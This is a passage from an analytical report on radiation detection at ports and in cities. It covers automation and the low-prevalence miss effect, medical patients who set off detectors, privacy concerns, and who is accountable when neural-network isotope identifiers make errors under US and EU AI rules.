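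Threats were far more common in all these experiments than at a real checkpoint. In the 2022 experiment, one image in eight contained a prohibited item. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers searched artificial baggage images and, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

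One explanation is that people who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold *t* by about 0.95 would increase misses from 7% to 30% and reduce false alarms, even if people could see as well as before. Another explanation is that people who repeatedly answer "no" can start to do so automatically, before they have finished looking, as described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

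Later tests found the effect outside the laboratory. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed about 12%. Airport officers also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

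People may be most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had less at stake than a security officer, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

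Real threats are even rarer at a port. In this account's first example, a million trucks produced 10,000 alarms and at most one threat, so at most 0.01% of alarms were real. A tenfold cut in nuisance alarms, like the one CBP officials reported from a port with ERNIE, would raise this to 0.1%, still below the rate of the rarest items in the game. Even then, an officer could work for decades without encountering a real threat.

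### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators. They also ask operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, although people are bad at watching for rare events. An operator who takes over is likely to face an unusual problem and so needs more skill than before, but skill fades without regular use.

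Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it manually, but their successors would lack that practice. The most successful automation, which needs human intervention least often, might therefore require the most spending on operator training.

The argument fits reachback closely. If software resolves the easy spectra, specialists will mainly see the ones it could not resolve, without the ordinary ones from which they learned what normal looks like. But Bainbridge relied on reasoning and examples and did not measure how fast skill fades, and the recent evidence from medicine is mixed.

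*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021, and then used it only on some dates. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The measure was the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

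That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres also did nearly twice as many of these examinations in the second period, 1,382 against 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which made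 room for patients on the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist reviewing the study considers remaining differences between the two groups of patients a major concern.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than before. An analysis of 20 randomised trials suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. If it did so here, something else must have lowered detection in that period, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some earlier trials overstated the benefit because doctors used to AI did worse in the comparison examinations without it, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

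*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
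| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors had gained up to two years of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

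If the Polish drop was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause, and a change in attention seems more likely. Those doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Neither study followed people who had gone years without doing the work unaided. Bainbridge described that situation, and reachback specialists might eventually face it.

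### The 1983 missile warning

People who want a human in the chain often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. The system was new, ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. His decision may have prevented a catastrophe, but it is a single case. By the statistical rule used earlier for portals, one success in one trial is compatible with officers being right in as few as 5% of such decisions. The case also became famous because he was right. And because the alarm was false, an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have made the same correct decision. Judging how well people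 override a system would require many trials, measuring how often they reject true warnings as well as false ones.

### From baggage to radiation

The airport experiments give good reason to expect both kinds of error at ports, because the causes are stronger there. Real threats are much rarer than in any of the experiments, and a far smaller share of alarms is correct. The screeners accepted alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms indicated a threat. If port officers did the same with radiation alarms, they would dismiss practically all of them.

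CBP's directive does not allow that, because it requires officers to resolve every confirmed alarm. The Swiss researchers recommend a similar rule for flagged bags. The cry-wolf effect could still make the inspection less careful. An officer who expects another load of tiles may accept the first harmless isotope on the display, much as some screeners stopped looking after a misplaced red frame.

Correcting the software's mistakes is also harder for the officer than for the screener. An experienced screener may recognise a bomb in an X-ray image that the software has missed, but an officer can recognise almost nothing in the smooth spectrum from a plastic panel. The officer can still notice that the cargo does not match its papers, or that the named isotope makes no sense for the load, and can take a second measurement. Those checks are valuable, but the airport experiments did not test them.

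The experiments also do not provide rates that CBP could use. The screeners who ignored 42% or 54% of true alarms were judging pictures in 15 seconds, and a port officer may do better or worse. CBP would need to measure how often officers accept a wrong but harmless identification, how often they call reachback when they should, and whether either rate changes after nuisance alarms fall. It would need separate figures for remote lanes, since the plan for Los Angeles and Long Beach would give each officer about 13 lanes.

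Measuring these rates requires a realistic stand-in for a threat, which is hard to find in other fields too. TSA tested a scanner at a UPS cargo hub in Louisville, where a computer examined images of up to 4,000 parcels a day. TSA could not use live explosives there, so it relied on a manufacturer's kit for testing image quality. According to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*, GAO found that TSA had not independently confirmed that the kit's results were a valid substitute for the probability of detection. A port that tested its officers with weak industrial sources would likewise have to show that the results applied to weapon material.

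### Seeded alarms

Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether their answer was right. Together with covert tests, it raises the share of images with a target to between 2% and 4%. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the feedback may also help motivation, since screeners otherwise seldom learn how well they are doing.

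The evidence for such tests is encouraging but limited. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. In the probe-trial study, known targets with feedback also reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often people had practised on the same kind of target. Testing port officers only with caesium might therefore do little to improve their response to uranium.

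Seeded tests take much less time when there are fewer nuisance alarms. For 2% of alarms to be tests, a port with 20,000 nuisance alarms a year would have to add about 408 tests, which would take 102 hours at 15 minutes each. If software cut the nuisance alarms to 2,000, about 41 tests would have the same effect and take about ten hours. The port could use a small part of the time it saved to run tests that keep its officers alert.

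A test must enter the chain before the step it is meant to check. A simulated spectrum on an officer's identifier shows how the officer responds but bypasses the portal software, so it can't show whether the software would have cleared a real threat. Testing the software requires a source in the vehicle or a signal added to the portal's raw data. Staff also need a reliable way to stop a test before other agencies respond, and officers must treat every alarm as real until someone tells them otherwise.

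Scores from these tests should also be read with some caution. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, notes that the reliability and validity of threat image projection data are poorly researched. For example, a screener might learn to recognise the inserted pictures and score well without getting better at finding real bombs.

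### Rotation and blind second readings

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, followed by a break of at least ten minutes. After a trial in which screeners worked remotely for up to an hour, CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023) suggested that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if people could stop when their concentration faded. Rotating officers who watch many lanes from one room is a sensible precaution against fatigue, but even a rested officer has little reason to expect a threat.

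Another idea is to rotate specialists between assisted and unassisted work, to preserve their skill through regular practice on ordinary spectra. The Polish centres in effect did this by switching the AI on and off by date, and detection still fell on the days without it. Given the study's other problems, this does not prove that alternation fails, but a port could not assume that it works without measuring performance on the unassisted days.

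A second reading helps most when the second person does not know the first answer. If two readers each miss 30% of threats and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%. In practice some threats are hard for everyone. Suppose that neither reader can recognise 20% of threats and that each misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but both together miss

0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)² ≈ 21%

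so the second reading removes less than a third of the misses. Showing the second reader the first answer, or the software's, would tend to make their errors more alike. Merely adding a partner may not help either: having two people search together was one of the six methods that failed in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among mammograms did not improve detection beyond what double reading achieved. For a port, the better choice depends on who is available. Officers can take inserted test cases during normal work, but a useful second reading of a spectrum requires a specialist. Radiological Triage already has two scientists analyse each case independently, though only after someone doubts a result and calls.

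CBP could extend that check to alarms that nobody doubted. Each year, specialists could read a random 200 of the 2,000 spectra that officers resolve, without seeing the officers' or the software's answers. Testers would mix in 22 threat spectra, so about one spectrum in ten would contain a threat, often enough to keep the specialists looking for one. At half an hour each, the 222 readings would take 111 hours a year. They would show how often officers accept wrong identifications and give the specialists practice on both ordinary cargo and threats.

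## Medical patients and others stopped by detectors

An officer who takes every alarm seriously will stop many people whose only contact with radiation was at a hospital appointment. Secondary inspection delays patients as it does containers, but patients also have to answer a stranger's questions about their illness and may be searched.

### How long a patient stays detectable

Police detectors can pick up gamma rays from nuclear medicine patients, who have swallowed or been injected with a radioactive drug. For a scan, a camera outside the body records these gamma rays. For a treatment, the radiation destroys diseased tissue, such as part of an overactive thyroid. An ordinary X-ray or CT scan leaves nothing radioactive in the body.

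The radiation fades because the isotope decays and because the body gets rid of the drug. The two rates add, so the effective half-life *T* is given by

1/*T* = 1/(physical half-life) + 1/(biological half-life)

Technetium-99m, the most common isotope in medical scans, has a physical half-life of 6 hours. If the body also removes half of the drug every 12 hours, the patient's radiation halves every 4 hours (1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4).

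A patient whose radiation starts at *k* times the weakest level a detector can pick up stays detectable for *T* × log₂ *k*, where *T* is the effective half-life, the time it takes for the radiation from the patient to halve. If *k* were 1,000, a value chosen only for illustration, that would be about ten half-lives. Based on the effective half-lives in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia* (Hoteling, Moore and colleagues, 2021), the patient would be detectable for 18 hours with fluorine-18, 40 hours with technetium-99m, 30 days with thallium-201 and 76 days with iodine-131. Doubling the detector's sensitivity adds only one half-life, but for iodine-131 that is about another week.

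Iodine patients are therefore the most likely to set off a detector long after they have stopped thinking about their treatment. In 2002, two New York doctors described such a patient in a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Police had strip-searched him twice at Manhattan subway stations in the three weeks after he took iodine-131 for a thyroid disease. At an effective half-life of 7.6 days, about 15% of the original radiation would remain after three weeks.

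The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned hospitals in 2003 that patients could set off security detectors. Clinics often give patients a card or letter with the isotope, the date of the procedure and a telephone number. A card is easy to forge, so an officer has to compare it with a measurement. A border officer with a handheld identifier can do that in minutes, but a city officer may have only a small detector that shows how strong the radiation is but not which isotope is emitting it.

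### Nineteen sensors on traffic lights

Hospital records show how many people receive radioactive drugs, but not how many of them would register on a street detector. To find out, Hoteling and colleagues used 19 sodium iodide detectors mounted on traffic signals in Northern Virginia. Each recorded a spectrum every second and sent it over the mobile network to a database. The array ran for 443 days, from July 2018 to October 2019.

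A program compared each spectrum with the sensor's usual background and flagged 86,165 anomalies. Two analysts reviewed 7,967 of them from the first 30 days, and events they disagreed on were inspected again and either resolved or discarded. About 40% of that month's anomalies were instrument errors, in which the count suddenly dropped. The analysts ended up with 3,555 labelled examples.

Technetium made up about 60% of these examples, and the seven rarest classes together made up less than 3%, so a model trained on them would have been biased towards technetium. The team balanced the classes by adding random variation to real spectra until each class had 300 examples for training and 300 for testing. It also merged the 1,024 energy channels into wider bins, because a passing car produces few counts in each channel. Four kinds of model each labelled about 80% of the test spectra correctly,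 and a fifth model combined their answers.

After removing faults, the team applied the combined model to 48,974 anomalies, and it assigned 90% of them to four classes. Three were medical: technetium-99m, iodine-131, and fluorine-18, which covered every isotope used in PET scans. The fourth was caesium-137, which construction companies use in density gauges. The paper doesn't give an overall split between medicine and industry. Technetium made up 65.5% of the medical anomalies. If it still made up about 60% of the total, as in the first month, roughly nine in ten anomalies were medical.

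| Isotope | Effective half-life | Share of medical procedures | Share of medical anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technetium-99m | 4 hours | 91.5% | 65.5% |
| Fluorine-18 | 110 minutes | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| Thallium-201 | 72 hours | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Iodine-131 | 7.6 days | 0.3% | 9.2% |

Iodine's share of anomalies was 27 times its share of procedures, which fits its long half-life. Fluorine's high share needs another explanation. One sensor stood near a clinic that used radioactive drugs. The procedure figures also come from a 2004 source, and PET scanning has become more common since then.

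The researchers checked the labels against the time of day. Most medical anomalies peaked just after noon. Caesium and iridium, which is used to X-ray welds, peaked twice, probably as workers drove to a site and back. Iodine peaked in the morning as well as at midday, as expected if patients were well enough to commute.

The team also drove known sources past the sensors. The model mislabelled cobalt-60 every time, usually as "rain", because the first month's traffic contained no cobalt for it to learn from.

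Each sensor recorded about seven anomalies a day, or 133 across the array. Some were surely repeat detections of the same person passing several sensors. Even so, police who stopped a car for each anomaly would have spent their days questioning medical patients and construction workers.

Some of the same researchers had already proposed a filter for this problem in *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (Ford, Hague and colleagues, 2019). Neural networks would screen out harmless sources at major public events, so that one spectroscopist could watch far more sensors and see only a short list of possible threats. In one test, which used a stand-in for an industrial gauge, a single-layer model recognised fewer than 20% of the examples, and a model with one more layer recognised almost all of them. But the tests used caesium, cobalt, barium, selenium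 and iridium, and none of the isotopes common in patients, so they provided no evidence on whether the filter would work for medical patients. A gauge also has the same spectrum whether its carrier is licensed or has stolen it, so someone may still need to check the carrier's paperwork.

### Detectors for city police

DHS's Securing the Cities program pays for detectors and training for police and other local agencies. It began in 2007 as a pilot in New York, Jersey City and Newark. By the end of fiscal 2023 it covered 13 regions and had awarded them about $300 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (2024).

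The standard equipment is a wearable detector the size of a mobile phone. Most models display the strength of the radiation on a scale of zero to nine and cannot tell a medical isotope from any other. An official in one region told GAO that, under state law, an alarm from such a detector was not enough to establish probable cause to stop or search someone. The region had not been giving the detectors to its police. It asked instead for wearable detectors that can identify isotopes, and CWMD agreed to work on a trial in 2024, although it worried about the price, the complexity and the extra training. Other regions had similar problems.

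That region had a good reason to wait, because an alarm that can't distinguish a heart patient from a smuggler is a poor basis for detaining anyone. But once a detector can identify isotopes, its identification becomes part of the officer's grounds for a search, and a wrong one could justify a search that the simpler detector's alarm could not.

The programme has had successes that didn't require stopping people. In October 2023 an off-duty Houston officer's detector gave an alert on a highway where it had alerted before. The repeat alert suggested a fixed source, which the officer traced to a scrapyard. Investigators found four discarded devices containing caesium-137. They identified no immediate threat to the public, but caesium-137 can cause burns and raise the risk of cancer, and terrorists could use it in a dirty bomb.

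It is hard to establish how often the detectors achieve something like this. In its own 2022 assessment, CWMD judged the five oldest regions effective but lacked the data to evaluate the eight newer ones. It wrote new performance measures in 2023 but did not plan to apply them until fiscal 2025. When GAO began interviewing regional officials that October, nearly all were unfamiliar with the new plan. GAO's examples of the measures include the share of officers trained and the share of regions that reach the programme's final phase on time, but none of the examples measures how many patients are stopped or how quickly officers let them go.

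A few regions also said that detections had seldom led directly to arrests, which made it harder to interest police departments. The detectors may still be useful, since they may deter some smugglers and real threats are extremely rare. But a city that counts neither its finds nor its mistaken stops cannot judge whether the finds justify the stops.

By November 2024, every region was using a new checklist for its quarterly reports, and CWMD expected to finish setting performance targets by March 2025, according to the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention*.

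Cities that asked for reimbursement in April 2025 received a letter saying that DHS had paused the grants indefinitely. Chicago sued on 16 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City Of Chicago v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Boston, Denver, San Francisco and Seattle joined the case a month later, according to the City of Chicago's *Chicago Is Joined by Major Cities* (2025). Local News Matters reported that San Francisco had recovered more than $400,000 of the $1.2 million it expected for the year, while DHS kept future spending on hold.

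When Congress dissolved CWMD in 2026, it kept the Securing the Cities programme running under the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). CWMD's training group also moved to FEMA, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026). FEMA may not pay grants more reliably than CWMD did. In its explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that FEMA's own preparedness grants for 2025 were still stalled nearly four months into the next fiscal year. It is unclear whether FEMA has adopted CWMD's performance measures. According to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, the administration's 2027 plan to revive CWMD inside the cybersecurity agency would also move Securing the Cities there.

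The number of detectors in use is still growing. In October 2026, the Massachusetts Department of Fire Services announced that a federal grant was equipping 200 of the state's hazardous-materials technicians with personal radiation detectors (*Grant Program Delivers 200 Personal Radiation Detectors to DFS Hazmat Technicians*, 2026).

### What the name of an isotope gives away

A detector that shows only intensity reveals that somebody is radioactive. If the detector also names the isotope, an officer who sees "iodine-131" can infer thyroid disease, and "lutetium-177" usually means cancer treatment. The isotope's name may spare the patient a search, but it also reveals a diagnosis to the officer and perhaps to a friend in the passenger seat.

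The officer doesn't always need to know which isotope was detected. An instrument could display "medical source" and send the isotope and spectrum to a reachback specialist, who doesn't need to know who the patient is. But the officer then couldn't check the isotope against the patient's card. Showing the isotope only when a patient offers a card, or when the specialist asks for a check, would keep most of the benefit of withholding it.

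Better identification also leaves some patients worse off. If a city's detectors alarmed on 10,000 patients a year and an identifier recognised 95% of them (both figures are invented), the other 500 would face an officer whose instrument had not identified a medical cause. The city should judge its equipment partly by what happens to them.

Officers may still need to stop someone who sets off a detector, but they hardly ever need to do a strip search. Gamma rays pass through clothing, so an officer can take a spectrum and find roughly where the source is on the body while the person stays dressed. Before any search, officers should take a second measurement, ask about recent medical treatment and call a specialist.

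Consent can't justify much of this scanning. Drivers do not agree to a scan by waiting at a red light, and few patients would forgo cancer treatment to avoid revealing it at a stadium gate. Warnings from clinics and signs at stadiums are worthwhile, but they do little for someone with no practical way to refuse. The case for scanning has to rest on need and on limits to what agencies do with the results.

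Those limits matter most when agencies add cameras. Hoteling and colleagues describe no cameras or number-plate readers in their array, but they chose its sites so that a vehicle crossing the area would probably pass a sensor. With a plate reader on each post, the network could follow an iodine patient's car for weeks and link the illness to the car's owner, who may not be the patient. Police have a legitimate use for a camera, since several cars may be at a junction when the alarm sounds, but they don't need to keep the picture once they know that the source was medical.

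Developers need to keep spectra to correct their models and search for sources the models missed. An agency can allow this and still protect the privacy of the people stopped by deleting images and license plate numbers within days and storing each spectrum with only an approximate time and place. An exact time would let anyone with another camera's footage work out whose car it was.

Someone who remains under suspicion should also get a prompt explanation from a person who understands the measurement. Beyond what the officer can read from the screen, a specialist can explain whether the spectrum fits the treatment and how long the patient is likely to keep setting off detectors. Radiological Triage aims to answer within an hour, which is a long wait for a patient at the roadside, so the officer should call as soon as the first check fails. Complaints and compensation can be handled after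 the patient has gone home.

In the explanatory statement for 2026, Congress gave DHS 180 days, or until late October, to report what personal information it collects, how it shares this information with local police, and how people can seek redress if a departmental risk assessment wrongly subjects them to extra screening. The request doesn't mention radiation alarms, and it may not cover detectors that DHS pays for but city police operate.

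### A detector in every phone

Longman and Fischbach (2026) argue for putting a gamma-ray spectrometer in every smartphone in *What if the smartphone in your pocket was also a radiation detector?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Phones would report their readings in real time, and server software would map the normal background and look for departures from it. They have promoted the idea since 2006 and estimate that it would cost a few dollars a phone. They think the network would start to work with tens of millions of phones, and they want it to include all 8.3 billion.

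Pooling counts from many phones is statistically sound. In an invented example, if one phone counts 100 background gamma rays in an hour, chance alone moves the figure by about 10, so nobody would notice a source that added 5. Four hundred phones in the same spot would count 40,000, with a chance variation of about 200, and the source would add 2,000. The gain depends on phones passing within a few metres of the source. Longman and Fischbach accept that the network would miss many kinds of hidden bomb, but argue that it would still catch smugglers who made mistakes and deter others.

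The phone-detection proposal calls for detection "without human intervention" and does not say who would resolve the alarms. If each phone raised one false alarm a year, the world would have about 23 million a day. Comparing nearby phones would remove most of these, because many phones seldom raise false alarms at once by chance. It would not remove alarms caused by patients, because their radiation is real and every phone around them would register it, with their own phone measuring it best. Even one patient alarm a day per million phones would mean 8,300 cases a day worldwide, enough to occupy about 520 specialists at half an hour per case. The rate would be far higher in countries where nuclear medicine is common.

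Longman and Fischbach answer the civil-liberties objection by saying that the data would be anonymous. Anonymous data could work for a map of background radiation, but an alarm is useful only if somebody can find the source, and when the source is a patient, that means identifying the patient.

The proposal is more convincing for finding lost sources than for catching smugglers. A discarded gauge in a scrapyard stays in place while thousands of phones pass it, so the server could collect readings for weeks before reporting a location. A rule that ignored moving sources would protect most patients outside their own homes, and local inspectors could probably handle the few remaining alarms. But the rule would also ignore a bomb in a moving truck, the threat Longman and Fischbach most want to stop.

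## Who answers when the software is wrong

A patient whom officers stop by mistake can complain, but nobody complains when they release a truck they should have held, because the smuggler keeps quiet and everyone else thinks nothing happened. The mistake is usually discovered only if the material turns up somewhere else. By then several agencies and companies have been involved, and each can blame another.

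### One truck released by mistake

In a hypothetical case, a radiation portal sounds an alarm as a truck enters a port, and an officer measures the truck with a handheld identifier that runs a neural network. The screen shows natural potassium with 93% confidence. The radiation level is low and the papers are in order, so the officer releases the truck. It is carrying a stolen radioactive source, which workers find in a warehouse eight months later.

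The identifier sends a spectrum to a specialist only if the network's confidence is below a set level. A few months before the truck arrived, an official lowered this review level from 95% to 90% because reachback specialists were getting more calls than they could answer. At 95%, a specialist would have received the truck's spectrum. In the developer's tests, the network wrongly cleared 2% of threat sources at the 95% level and 5% at the 90% level.

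| Who | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The miss rate at each review level, mostly from simulated spectra | The training data, and whether the screen can show "unknown" |
| Buying agency | The developer's full test report | The contract's requirements, and whether to pay for an outside test |
| Official who set the review level | How many calls each level would produce, but not how many threats it would miss | The review level |
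| Operating agency | That calls had halved, and that tests with hidden sources were overdue | Training, staffing and spot checks by specialists |
| Officer | The isotope and confidence on the screen, the radiation level and the papers | A second measurement or a call to a specialist |

The official who could have reversed the change never saw how it affected missed detections, and the officer, who knew least about the network, made the final decision. In practice, the chain of responsibility can be longer. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has led the integration of US portals since 2003.

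### When nobody could predict the error

People normally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may leave nobody who meets this standard. An engineer who writes every rule of a program can, in principle, work out what it will do. With a neural network, the engineer chooses the structure and the training data, but the behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote or can read as rules. If the machine keeps learning in use, its maker has even less control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility won't cover some of the harm they do.

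In the invented case, the tests had shown roughly how often the network would make this kind of mistake, although nobody could have predicted that it would mistake this particular source for potassium. The lower review level would let through three more of every 100 threat sources, and the official could have asked for that figure. People can hold a drug company responsible for hiding a known rate of side effects, even though the company can't say which patients will suffer them.

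The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggested, at least for a network whose weights stay fixed between releases. It would be wider for software that adjusts itself to its surroundings, like the detector models in Livermore's later research. It would also be wider if nobody had thought to test the type of source that was stolen, because there would be no miss rate to ask for. Even then, the buying agency would have known which sources the tests included and could have asked about the rest.

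### Why the officer gets the blame

An inquiry may well start with the officer, whose name is on the release. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident can settle on an operator who had little control over the system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had ordered a valve to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the public blame still fell on the operators. Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operators take the blame and what they protect is the technology's reputation.

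The officer in the invented case fits this description. They used the instrument the agency supplied to identify a cause for the alarm, as CBP's directive requires. The officer could still have called a specialist, but the official had lowered the review level to prevent calls about results like this one.

Elish's examples are a few well-known accidents, so they show that operators can absorb blame in this way but not how often they do. They also don't mean that every operator is blameless. If the papers had listed steel pipes, which contain hardly any potassium, the officer would have had a good reason to doubt the screen. Agencies can blame each other too, as CBP and CWMD did over the replacement portals.

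### Two conditions for human control

An officer pressed the button that released the truck, so a person was formally in control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a higher standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

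The identifier fails the tracking condition because it responded only to the network's confidence, although the people who run the port have a good reason to send unfamiliar spectra to a specialist. A network can be very confident about a spectrum unlike anything in its training data, so a separate measure of unfamiliarity would help. Deciding whose reasons should count is harder. The lower review level served the operating agency's wish for fewer calls very well, but the public wants fewer misses, and the tracking condition doesn't settle how to rank the two.

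The case also fails the tracing condition, even though many people were involved. The developer understood the network but could reasonably think that the review level was the agency's responsibility. The official knew who would answer for the level but didn't understand what lowering it would do. This diagnosis suggests a cheap remedy, which is to require officials to see the miss rates before they can change the level. The diagnosis is therefore more useful to an agency than Matthias's argument, which leaves it little to do except avoid the technology.

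### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a more direct proposal in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). Before a military uses an autonomous weapon, a person of sufficiently high standing would agree to answer for what it does, even if that agreement is the person's only connection to a particular death.

At the port, a named official would sign for the review level before it took effect, so an investigator would know whom to ask first. But an official who signs without seeing the miss rates, or who isn't free to refuse, will take the blame much as the officer would have. The arrangement is fair if the official receives the test results, can reject the change and has the budget for an alternative, such as more specialists.

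Someone also has to remain responsible for a risk after the official who accepted it leaves the job. An official who accepted a risk at CWMD, for example, may since have moved to another agency or left the government. Whoever took over the equipment should have had to accept responsibility for each of those risks in writing.

### What the White House requires

US agencies already have a rule that requires such a signature. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The White House budget office (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the practices. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

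AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including civil liberties, human health and public safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also train operators, monitor performance, provide a fail-safe where feasible and offer human review to people harmed by a decision.

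OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including weapons detection in law enforcement. A CBP program that looks for nuclear material could count as one of these uses. If not, it could still meet the general definition of high-impact, which includes public safety. OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so the memorandum covers ERNIE but not a fixed alarm threshold, although both can clear a truck without an officer looking at it. OMB also excludes "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified, military and intelligence systems. A CBP portal doesn't obviously fit that category, but an agency could argue that a particular system does.

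The phrase "a principal basis" is more open to dispute. Just Security points out that an output can meet this standard by being an important factor in a decision, even if it isn't the main one. But DHS has often treated a tool as having no impact on rights if a person reviews its output. DHS could make the same argument about the handheld identifier, since the officer decides whether to release the truck. That argument is weak, because an officer who can't read a spectrum has little else on which to base the decision. It fails for portal software that clears a truck without an alarm, because no person reviews that result. OMB also states that AI can be found high-impact with or without human oversight, and that risks count even when AI "silently declines to take an action".

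If the agency in the invented case had followed the memorandum, someone would have had to sign to accept the risk, and proper monitoring would have revealed the effect of the new review level. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" includes a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading, and lowering the review level would probably qualify. OMB also encourages agencies to check that developers haven't trained their systems on the test data. Such a check should catch preparation like the portal contractors' practice runs in 2007.

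However, the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a victim couldn't sue an agency for ignoring it. Its definition of an agency excludes contractor-run defence laboratories such as Livermore, so when CBP uses Livermore's software, the duties fall on CBP. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilot programmes are exempt. Some of the safeguards also do little when the software misses a source. A driver whom officers wrongly hold can ask for a review, but people who might be hurt by a source that officers let through don't know there is anything to appeal.

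CBP's own directive, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (DHS, 2025), assigns roles and requires impact assessments for systems that affect safety or civil rights.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places similar duties on "high-risk" systems, but most radiation portals probably fall outside that class. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A port detector may not qualify for that exemption, because it also finds contaminated scrap metal and lost industrial sources. But even if the Act applies, its list of high-risk border uses concerns people, including lie detectors, the examination of visa and asylum applications, and software that assesses the risk posed by somebody entering a country. The last of these might cover a program that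 scans pedestrians, but not one that scans containers, so a European port could run software like ERNIE on cargo without the Act's high-risk duties.

As passed, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest. For cargo portals, which uses are on the list matters more than the delay.

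### The Homeland Security inventory

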